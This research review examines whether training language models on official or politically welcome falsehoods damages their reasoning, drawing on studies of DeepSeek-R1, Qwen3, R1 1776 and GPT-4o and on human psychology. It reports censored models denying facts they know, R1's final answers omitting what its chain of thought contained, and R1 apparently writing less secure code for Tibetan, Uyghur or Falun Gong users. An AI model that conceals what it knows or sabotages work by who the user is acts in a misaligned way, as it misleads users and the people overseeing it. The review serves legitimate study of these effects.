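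*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after it. This is useful to a developer who wants to know the total loss, but it includes any loss that fine-tuning on harmless examples would also have caused, so it doesn't isolate the loss due to safety. *SAVeR²* proposes to avoid the tax by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then training it on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check.

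The format problem could also affect training on palatable falsehoods. An official line is often a short stock reply, and a developer might train a reasoning model to give it without reasoning first. The model could then start to reason less on other questions too. This could happen whether the official line was true or false, so the scores of a matched control trained on equally short true replies would fall just as much.

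### Refusal and hallucination

Training a model to refuse could make it less truthful if it uses some of the same components to refuse and to make things up. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some attention heads in Llama-3-8B contributed to both refusals and false answers. They suggest that safety training can suppress factual knowledge as a side effect.

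Their main experiments test the reverse effect, in which making a model more truthful weakens its refusals. They found a direction in the model's activations that produces false answers and steered the model away from it with increasing strength.

| Strength of steering away from false answers | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful requests that succeeded (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
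| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

These results don't show that refusal training causes hallucination. To show that, an experimenter would have to train one copy of a model to refuse and a matched control to answer, then compare their accuracy on harmless questions. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in many ways, so it may have weakened refusals for reasons unrelated to truth.

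A model that refuses less is not necessarily more truthful. As an example of a truthful answer, Mahmoud and colleagues print a reply to a question about race and crime that the ordinary model had refused to answer. The reply lists six crime rates, all with the digits 44 just before the decimal point, so the model probably made them up.

### How the studies compare

None of these studies trains a model on a political falsehood and then tests it on long reasoning problems. *Knowingly Wrong* used the falsehoods most similar to political ones, but its tests were short and it didn't cover models that write a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues used harder problems and a reasoning model, but trained it to refuse. It would not be especially difficult to train copies of a reasoning model to say that Trump won in 2020 or that men and women are equally tall, train controls on true answers of the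 same length and tone, and test all of them on competition mathematics.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Control | Reasoning measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | False food-safety answers | Accurate answers, in a plain and a wellness style | GSM8K | 15.8 points below the plain control |
| Graham and colleagues | Slanted but defensible political answers | Original model and balanced answers | GSM8K | Within 1 point of the original |
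| *Knowingly Wrong* | One false fact at a time | True answers about the same fact | MMLU, without written working | Within about 1 point for the two facts tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmer replies with the same content | Original models, and cold replies for three of them | GSM8K and MMLU | Little change, except in the smallest model on MMLU; 7.43 points more errors on other questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Safer responses to harmful questions | Model before safety training | AIME, GPQA and MATH500 | 7 to 31 points lower on average |
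| Mahmoud and colleagues | Steering towards truthful answers | Unsteered model | None; they measured truthfulness and refusal | More truthful, but refused less |
| Lobo and colleagues | Ordinary questions and answers | Models before fine-tuning | GSM8K with written working | Lower in all three models |

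## Evidence from politically restricted models in use

Some chatbots already in use have had the kind of political training that laboratory studies only approximate. Chinese rules require developers to correct models that produce prohibited content, and many Chinese models repeat the government's line on Taiwan or refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The best-studied of these models is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes a chain of thought, and anyone can download its weights.

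These models are a natural test because their restrictions are real, but they are a poor one because the effect of those restrictions is hard to isolate. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how it trained R1 to follow the official line, and there is no version of R1 that had the same training without the political part. Comparing R1 with an American model doesn't solve this, because the two differ in size, data and training methods, and American models have political restrictions too. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models. They concluded that most of the models censor politics to some extent, although the study counted only refusals, not false statements.

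### Restricted models often know the truth

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues looked for belief conflict in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, so the results don't show how often it says false things in general.

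The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones. When the researchers showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was truthful almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. The smaller Qwen model mentioned 26 percent of the relevant facts across ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it mentioned 73 percent. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

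Letting the models reason before answering did not significantly change their honesty. Newer and larger models are restricted too. Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.5 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the same questions, even though all three reasoned first.

### DeepSeek's reasoning compared with its answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) checked whether R1's final answers leave out content that appears in its chain of thought. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have censored, and added 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each topic.

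R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 of the sensitive topics. For another 72, about 11 percent, the chain of thought used words from the topic but the final answer used none of them. In one example, the answer was plainly about something else. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None involved the 20 ordinary topics or the sensitive topics about technology or the environment.

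The researchers also tried to find out how R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning. They gave each chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and compared V3's answer with R1's. On particular events, the words that most often appeared only in V3's answers included "objective", "fact" and "transparency". On broader themes, they included "data" and "government". R1's answers on those themes more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

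The word counts are weaker evidence than the 72 answers. V3 is a different model and would word things differently anyway. A chain of thought also contains notes on how to answer, such as a reminder to be objective, and V3 may have copied those words into its answers. V3 has political restrictions too, so its answers don't show what an unrestricted model would say. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own online service, where a separate filter could have changed some replies.

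In other cases R1 doesn't reason at all. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 gave a stock reply favorable to China for 97.3 percent of them and refused the rest, in both cases with an empty chain of thought. The researchers used the missing reasoning to identify censored replies, so their figures can't show how often R1 reasons before giving the official line. But they do show that R1 can produce many false or evasive answers without first arguing for them.

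### Adding censored answers to a model's training

Naseh and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to providing the missing comparison between models that differ only in their censorship training. They fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 0 to 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The copy trained without censored replies serves as a control.

| Censored replies added | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH500 (school mathematics) |
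|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

Training with thirty censored replies was enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The researchers conclude that its reasoning scores were largely unaffected, and the table mostly supports this. Every copy trained with censored replies scored lower than the control on MATH500, by 1.8 to 4.6 points, but adding more replies didn't increase the loss. Even if the replies had no effect, the control would score highest of the seven copies about one time in seven. On GPQA, none of the copies trained with censored replies scored below the control.

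The more censored replies the researchers added, the more often the model answered unrelated questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing a chain of thought. Those answers weren't necessarily wrong, but they came with no written reasoning to inspect.

The likely cause is the short form of the replies, as with Huang and colleagues' refusals, although there was no control with equally short true replies. R1's replies also mix falsehoods with political positions. One reply claims that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, although the Qing dynasty first annexed it in the 1680s, and then predicts reunification and praises the Party's leadership.

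### Trigger words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention something politically sensitive in China. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 settings that were irrelevant to the coding, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

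Another language model rated the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human also rated 85 of the replies, and the model was right 91 percent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

Without any trigger words, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent was vulnerable. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, so CrowdStrike's headline claim that the risk rises by "up to 50%" describes a relative increase.

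The Tibet figure is the only rate CrowdStrike gives for a setting with triggers. It gives none for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so readers can't tell from this figure alone which part of the phrase mattered. Each setting produced only 250 replies. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, and the replies were independent, chance would produce an increase this large in one or two of the other 120 settings. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but without the full rates nobody else can check how it allowed for testing so many settings.

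In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. One had a working sign-up form but left its administration page open to anyone. Websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws, although CrowdStrike gives no figures for them.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. It often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its chain of thought and then refused in a single sentence. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without outside filters, so R1's weights alone can produce this kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer. That makes it more plausible that the model itself caused some of the mismatches that Qiu and colleagues found.

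CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may be a case of emergent misalignment. Training R1 to support the Party may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, so that it behaved badly when they appeared in a prompt. The company says it lacks the information to settle the cause. A DeepSeek model can at least develop conditional misalignment, since Dubiński and colleagues found that training DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code led to other bad behaviour, in the same pattern as in GPT-4o. But their experiment did not test whether political training can lead to insecure code, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires.

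CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Llama 70B on R1's output, and says that models of this kind often reacted to the triggers even more strongly than R1. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the same smaller model censored only 0.15 percent of the prompts that R1 censored. These results fit poorly with CrowdStrike's explanation, because if political training caused the insecure code, a model with almost none of the censorship would probably show less of the effect. The smaller model might have picked up R1's associations without its stock replies. Or both models might have learned from ordinary text to treat these groups as suspicious or dangerous, in which case R1's political training may have contributed little to the insecure code.

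CrowdStrike sells security products, and a risk in a popular Chinese model is good for its business, so an independent test would be valuable. The closest later study appears to be *SecDrift* (2026), which varied the industry the code was for but did not test political triggers. It found that the choice of model affected security more consistently than the industry did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for only 43 percent of the prompts, so the study provides little evidence about R1. A good replication would give R1 and several newer models the same coding task for Tibet, an uncontroversial region, and a disputed region outside China.

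### Removing the restrictions

If political restrictions make a model's reasoning worse, removing them might improve it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, removed them from R1 and called the result R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them. It then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers, each with a chain of thought. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* notes that Perplexity hasn't disclosed where those answers came from.

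In Perplexity's tests, the original R1 censored about 85 percent of sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none. Naseh and colleagues also found no censored replies from R1 1776 on their 10,030 prompts. Perplexity claims in its model card, *R1 1776*, that removing the censorship had no effect on core reasoning. On AIME, R1 1776 scored 79.8 percent and the original 80.96 percent. On the other three public benchmarks, the scores differed by a few tenths of a point. These gaps are too small to mean much. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that scores for smaller models trained on R1's output vary substantially with minor changes in how a test is run.

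An outside test at first seemed to contradict Perplexity. In *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, a user called sszymczyk gave R1 and R1 1776 quizzes about family trees. Each quiz lists who is whose ancestor or descendant and asks how two of the people are related, so the larger quizzes require long chains of deduction. R1 1776 did much worse than R1 on the larger quizzes. Its chain of thought began normally but then lost its spaces, switched to capitals and became unreadable.

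Perplexity's engineers traced the problem to a fault in the system that ran the model, not in the model itself. After they fixed it, sszymczyk repeated the test using credits from Perplexity. The updated results are on the benchmark's page, *lineage-bench*, published by fairydreaming.

| Family-tree quizzes | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776, first test | R1 1776, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people | 96.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
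| 64 people | 78.0% | 20.5% | 85.0% |
| All 800 quizzes | 91.7% | 70.9% | 93.4% |

R1 1776 now scored slightly higher than the original, but with 200 quizzes of each size, chance could explain the difference. On still harder quizzes with 128 people, sszymczyk found almost no difference.

These quizzes have an advantage over standard benchmarks because a program generates new ones for each test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, acknowledges that R1's training data may have included questions from benchmarks released before 2024. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right even if its reasoning has become worse.

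The equal scores are good evidence that R1's restrictions weren't suppressing an ability that the model would regain without them. But they don't show that the original political training was harmless. Suppose R1 would have scored 85 percent on a test without any political training, and the training reduced this to 81. Perplexity's fine-tuning might then make the model willing to discuss Tiananmen without restoring the lost ability, so both versions would score 81. The scores could also be equal because removing the restrictions helped the model and training on 40,000 new examples harmed it by the same amount. Perplexity could test for this by fine-tuning another copy of R1 on 40,000 examples about uncontroversial topics.

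The tests also cover only subjects unrelated to politics. A family-tree quiz can't show whether R1 reasons badly about subjects like Chinese economic statistics, where an official falsehood could affect the answer.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks after the company changed it to be more "politically incorrect". The case seems to show that political adjustments can make a model behave badly. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, say the change was apparently to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation.

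Changing a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the episode reveals little about training. The instruction also didn't require Grok to say anything false. It does show that a brief instruction about political tone can have effects its author presumably didn't want, perhaps because the model treats it as a description of the character it should play. But a company can delete a bad instruction within minutes, while it may not know how to undo bad training.

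### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods, which make a model behave as its developer intends, work equally well for suppressing facts. RLHF, for example, rewards the answers that raters prefer, so a government can get the answers it wants by choosing the raters and setting their guidelines. China's internet regulator reportedly has developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

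They distinguish three stages at which someone can control a model. These stages also help in working out when a restriction might affect reasoning.

| Stage | Method | Likely effect on what the model treats as true |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Remove unwelcome facts from the training data | The model never learns them |
| Fine-tuning | Reward the official answer | The model may know the truth and deny it |
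| Use | Add hidden instructions or filter the output | The model's weights and knowledge stay the same |

Only fine-tuning is likely to create a lasting belief conflict. A censor could avoid the conflict by filtering the pretraining data, but Ball and Hackemann note that this takes enormous computing power and control of the whole training process. The model would also lack the removed facts, so it would make mistakes about anything that depends on them. Ball and Hackemann also cite evidence that Western models censor their answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped much of the available Chinese text.

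Their argument is open to fair objections. A government that wants to control AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in democracies may stop officials from dictating answers. Ball and Hackemann accept that alignment research is necessary, since the same methods stop models from helping terrorists or encouraging suicide. They recommend outside audits and competition between developers rather than halting the research.

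DeepSeek's R1 was among the best reasoning models of early 2025 despite its political restrictions. This suggests that training a model on official falsehoods does not badly damage its reasoning, at least in mathematics and logic, so censors may not have to choose between an obedient model and a capable one. The training could still cause less severe damage, but only DeepSeek could easily measure it, by training a second R1 without the political examples.

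## People who say what they do not think

DeepSeek-R1 repeats the official line on Taiwan and still does well at mathematics, and some people have managed something similar. Andrey Kolmogorov worked in the Soviet Union all his life, stayed on tolerable terms with the state, and laid the foundations of modern probability theory. If models resemble Kolmogorov, a developer could train one to say acceptable things without harming the rest of its thinking. But many psychologists think people gradually come to believe what they say in public. If the same is true of models, training one on a palatable falsehood would also change what it treats as true.

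### Keeping a private opinion

The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. After decades of publicly agreeing with communist rule, many citizens still disliked it. They hid this from one another, so each of them expected that opposing it openly would be lonely and dangerous. Once some crowds had protested safely, others stopped pretending.

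The philosopher Leo Strauss argued in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952) that persecution can't stop a philosopher from thinking independently, or even from publishing his views, because a skilled author can hide them between the lines for careful readers. Strauss's critics reply that a reader who looks for hidden messages can find almost anything.

Strauss and Kuran both thought that hiding the truth harms people who hear only the public version, even if it doesn't harm the person hiding it. Strauss noted that many people form opinions by choosing between views they hear in public, so a censor who leaves only one view takes away their independence. Kuran argued that people who never hear a criticism may eventually be unable to think of it.

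The blogger Scott Alexander described another harm in *Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning* (2017). He imagines authorities who insist that thunder comes before lightning. Almost nothing practical depends on this, so a prudent scientist can recite it and get back to work. But the authorities can't admit that the doctrine is a formality, so they have to present it as a discovery. A curious student who believes what people say about free inquiry will then check it and get into trouble, and over time science loses the people who check claims.

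In this story, the harm comes from driving out good scientists, not from damage to the minds of people who recite the doctrine. A developer could do something similar to a model by penalising every answer that checks an official claim against other evidence, since this would also penalise careful checking. Yudkowsky's worry about false rules of reasoning would then apply, even if the false claim were trivial.

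### Students' public and private answers

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) measured how much people's public statements differ from their private ones. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised one group anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers and names.

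On average, the public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer than the private ones to the end of the scale that students considered more acceptable on campus. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a student from the middle of the private answers to about the 59th percentile. The shift was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

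Braghieri's study is good evidence that some people adjust their answers to the audience, but it doesn't show that they keep their private beliefs indefinitely. Braghieri compared two groups at one time and did not check whether the students who answered publicly later changed their minds. The statements were mostly opinions, so a student who adjusted an answer was usually not asserting a false fact.

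The pressure at this university favored the left, but it can favor any side. Braghieri cites research from Saudi Arabia, where young men underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. When the researchers told some married men the true level of support, those men became more willing to let their wives take jobs. The men's own opinions may have been reasonable even though they misjudged their peers' opinions.

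### What a group loses

A listener can sometimes recover the truth from distorted statements. Suppose every student adds 2 points to their real answer to seem more agreeable, and everyone knows it. A listener who hears 8 can subtract 2 and learn that the student's real answer is 6. But if half of the students add 4 points and the other half add nothing, a listener who hears 8 can't tell whether the real answer is 4 or 8. Braghieri proves more generally that distortion loses information when people differ enough in how much they care about their image.

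The Santa Barbara students' public answers contained 25 to 50 percent less information than their private ones. Braghieri measured this by how much the answers revealed about the students' demographic characteristics and about choices they made in the study for real rewards. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, reports a loss of 30 to 50 percent for the version of Braghieri's study published in 2024.

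Those figures assume a listener who understands perfectly how people distort their answers, which real students did not. In a second experiment, Braghieri paid students to predict the first experiment's results accurately. They were fairly good at guessing the average distortion but bad at guessing who was responsible for it. Most failed to identify political ideology as the main factor, and many wrongly expected white and male students to distort their answers more than others. They also took public agreement with a political statement as a much better sign of someone's ideology than it was.

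People can withhold the truth even from someone they want to help. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises but doesn't want to seem biased. Suppose an economist with no prejudice against immigrants finds that an immigration program is failing. If prejudiced economists would report the same thing, she may keep quiet to protect her reputation. When advisers care enough about their reputations, the listener learns nothing from them, even if every adviser knows the truth and reasons well.

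The best-known historical case is Lysenkoism. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favored, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired during their lives. In 1948, the Soviet agricultural academy made his views official doctrine. The authorities dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had died in prison in 1943.

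Many Soviet biologists still knew that genes existed, and nothing suggests that denying it in public made them worse at logic. But they couldn't publish corrections, criticise a bad experiment or teach their students what they knew. Farms adopted methods that nobody could openly test. Young biologists who learned only Lysenko's theory had never learned the truth, so they weren't hiding it when they repeated the theory.

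### When people believe what they have said

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that people who say things they don't believe will often move toward believing them. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict, and they often reduce it by changing an attitude. Someone who has defended a policy they dislike can't take back what they said, so they may decide that the policy isn't so bad.

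Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this at Stanford in 1959. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then offered them money to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. Students paid $1 to lie gave an average rating of 1.35, those paid $20 gave −0.05, and those who hadn't lied gave −0.45. Festinger argued that $20 is a good reason to lie, so a student who gets it feels little conflict, whereas a student who lies for $1 has no such excuse and concludes that the tasks were fairly interesting.

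Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much money they got. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either reminded them that they could refuse or told them to do it. The theory predicts that the first group will change their minds more, since they can't blame the experimenter. But many of these studies were tiny. A 1983 experiment had ten people in each group and a reported effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

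Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated that experiment with improvements in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), recruiting 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. The researchers had asked most of them to give their opinion on a scale from 1 to 9 at least a week earlier.

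| What the students wrote | Average change in attitude | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, after a reminder that they could refuse | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Arguments about other topics, after a reminder that they could refuse | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Having a choice made no detectable difference, although the students who received the reminder felt freer. Writing arguments for the policy did make a difference. Students who did so freely ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to it than those who wrote about something else, but they still strongly opposed it, averaging 2.60 out of 9.

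These results count against the classic theory but still suggest that speech can change opinion a little. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Discomfort probably wasn't the cause, because the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favorable to the policy than the others. In *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024), the replication team answers its critics and raises wider concerns about small samples and poor research practices in the field. An essay that takes at most five minutes is also a weak test of what years of public conformity do to opinion. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks at evidence from outside psychology, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

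In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read an ambiguous description of a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later their own memories and opinions of the man had shifted the same way. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues later found that people's memories shifted when they slanted the message to reach a shared understanding with the listener, but not when they did it for a reward.

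If models worked like Echterhoff's participants, a model that gave acceptable answers only to earn reward in RLHF would keep an accurate view of the facts. But the participants knew why they were slanting the message, and a model may have no equivalent knowledge.

### Lying and self-deception

Lying also takes effort. Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies in *Lying Takes Time* (2017) and found that people respond about one standard deviation more slowly when they lie than when they tell the truth. The usual explanation is that the truth comes to mind first and the liar has to suppress it. The delay is normally a fraction of a second. These studies measured the lies themselves, so they don't show that a liar reasons worse afterwards.

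R1 seems to show the opposite pattern, since it gave its stock political replies without reasoning first. A person who has recited a slogan hundreds of times may not need to suppress anything either.

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers think that the effort of lying helps explain why people deceive themselves. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), they argue that liars give themselves away by seeming nervous, controlling themselves too carefully, or having to think too hard. Someone who believes the falsehood avoids all of this, so evolution may have favored people who could convince themselves before convincing others.

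One objection is that a liar would gain little from sincerely believing the lie, because people are bad at spotting lies anyway. In typical experiments they are right about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments involve strangers with little at stake, and that friends and relatives can question a liar repeatedly over years.

In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found some evidence that debaters at international competitions came to think the facts favored the side their team had been randomly assigned. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing both sides' arguments nor higher payments for accuracy removed it. The debaters were experienced and knew their side had been chosen at random, so people who know why they are saying something can still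 be persuaded by it.

### Partisan arithmetic

A person who generally reasons well may also reason badly when one answer is more welcome. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented medical trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the skin cream | 223 | 75 |
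| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Of the patients who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to make rashes worse. Many people instead notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime rose or fell. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer sometimes pleased the left and sometimes the right.

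People on both sides did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Surprisingly, the gap was larger among those who were good with numbers (about 45 percentage points) than among the rest (about 25). Kahan's explanation is that skilled people work through the figures only when they dislike the obvious answer.

People's politics may well bias how they read figures, but the finding that being good at arithmetic makes this bias worse has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce it, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The finding would matter for AI because, if models behaved the same way, more capable models would be better at defending welcome falsehoods.

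The design would work well for models. An experimenter could train one model to repeat an acceptable political falsehood and a matched control to deny it, then show both models the same figures twice, once as results from a medical trial and once as evidence about the falsehood. If the first model got the medical version right and the political version wrong, it would be able to do the arithmetic but would not be using it when the answer contradicted the falsehood.

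### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), the psychologists Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues ran a dissonance experiment on GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic, then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge of him and the world. In half of the 900 trials in their larger study, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

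The table gives GPT-4o's average opinion of Putin in standard deviations, where 0 is the average over all the trials.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favorably after writing a positive essay about him than after writing a negative one, and the difference was larger when it supposedly had a choice of which to write. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the difference with a choice was 1.5 points for his leadership and 2 points for his impact on Russia, both on seven-point scales. The researchers got similar results with essays about Xi Jinping and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

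Lehr and colleagues concede that much of this has a simple explanation, since praise for Putin earlier in the conversation makes more praise likely. But they argue that this can't explain why choice mattered. To check whether GPT-4o wrote better and therefore more persuasive essays when it could choose, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. The effect of choice remained after they adjusted for quality. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

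The gap between the two kinds of essay was 2.32 standard deviations when the model was given a choice and 1.76 when it was not. The shift was about three quarters as large without a choice, so the simple explanation may cover most of the result. Lehr and colleagues call the effects enormous by human standards, but the comparison is not quite fair. The usual measure divides a shift by the spread of the answers, and one model answering the same questions repeatedly probably varies less than hundreds of people would.

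Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether the model has to write the essay itself for its opinion to change. They repeated the first study but sometimes supplied a finished essay in the user's message. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin still moved in the direction of the essay. Dissonance can't explain this shift, because someone who only reads an essay has done nothing that conflicts with their beliefs. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, which was the main evidence for dissonance. They respond to that evidence by arguing that small changes in a prompt often have strange effects on models.

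*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) claims that new data invalidate the criticism and repeats that GPT-4o only mimics human dissonance. Other research suggests that authorship can affect how a model responds to content. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared models' responses to content labelled as their own, the user's or another AI's. GPT-4o's responses differed greatly depending on the label, and no model gave the user's content more weight than its own.

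It is odd that GPT-4o was sensitive to choice, as psychology textbooks say people are, when the thousands of students in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues were not. The model may have learned this from descriptions of how people are supposed to behave. Lehr has said that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way group biases are, but textbooks describe these experiments in detail.

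Language models can simulate such theories when given them explicitly. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated characters built from language models, with decision rules based on three theories, including Festinger's. These characters changed their attitudes in the expected ways. A minimal character, used for comparison, did not change its attitude in any of the experiments.

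Writing the essays did not change GPT-4o's weights, so the study provides little evidence about what training on falsehoods does to a model. But it suggests that within a single conversation, a model that writes a persuasive case for an official falsehood may give more slanted answers to later questions, even if it was accurate before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A citizen who repeats the party line at work can think about it at home, where nobody rewards or punishes the thought. A model has similar privacy only if its developer leaves its reasoning ungraded. Even then, training on the final answer changes the weights the model uses to reason, whereas paying a press officer to say something doesn't directly change his brain. This is a good reason to doubt that models resemble Kolmogorov.

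This reason is not decisive, because a model can learn to deny a fact while retaining it, as some of the models in *Knowingly Wrong* did. Learning to deny the harvest figure when someone asks for it may take a smaller change to the weights than erasing everything the model has learned about the harvest.

People also have motives that models may lack. Kuran's citizens feared punishment, and Festinger's students supposedly wanted to feel consistent. But training can have the same effect as a motive. If raters penalise answers that seem insincere, such as ones that hedge or contradict an earlier reply, a model that still treats the official figure as false would be penalised more often than one that believes it. Training would therefore tend to make the model believe the falsehood. This is von Hippel and Trivers's theory with raters in place of suspicious neighbours. Raters who saw only one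 short answer at a time would create much less of this pressure. An experimenter could test this by training two models on the same falsehood, with raters who ask follow-up questions of only one of them.

People and models also differ in what they remember. People who lied to keep their jobs usually remember doing it, and they can stop when the danger has passed. A model doesn't normally keep a record of its training, only the weights that resulted from it. It may be able to describe some of its habits, but it can't look up which answers raters rewarded for being true and which for being welcome. Still, it may not need that knowledge to stop. When Casademunt and colleagues trained a censored Qwen model to be honest about unrelated subjects, it started to mention many of the facts it had left out, much as people did in 1989.

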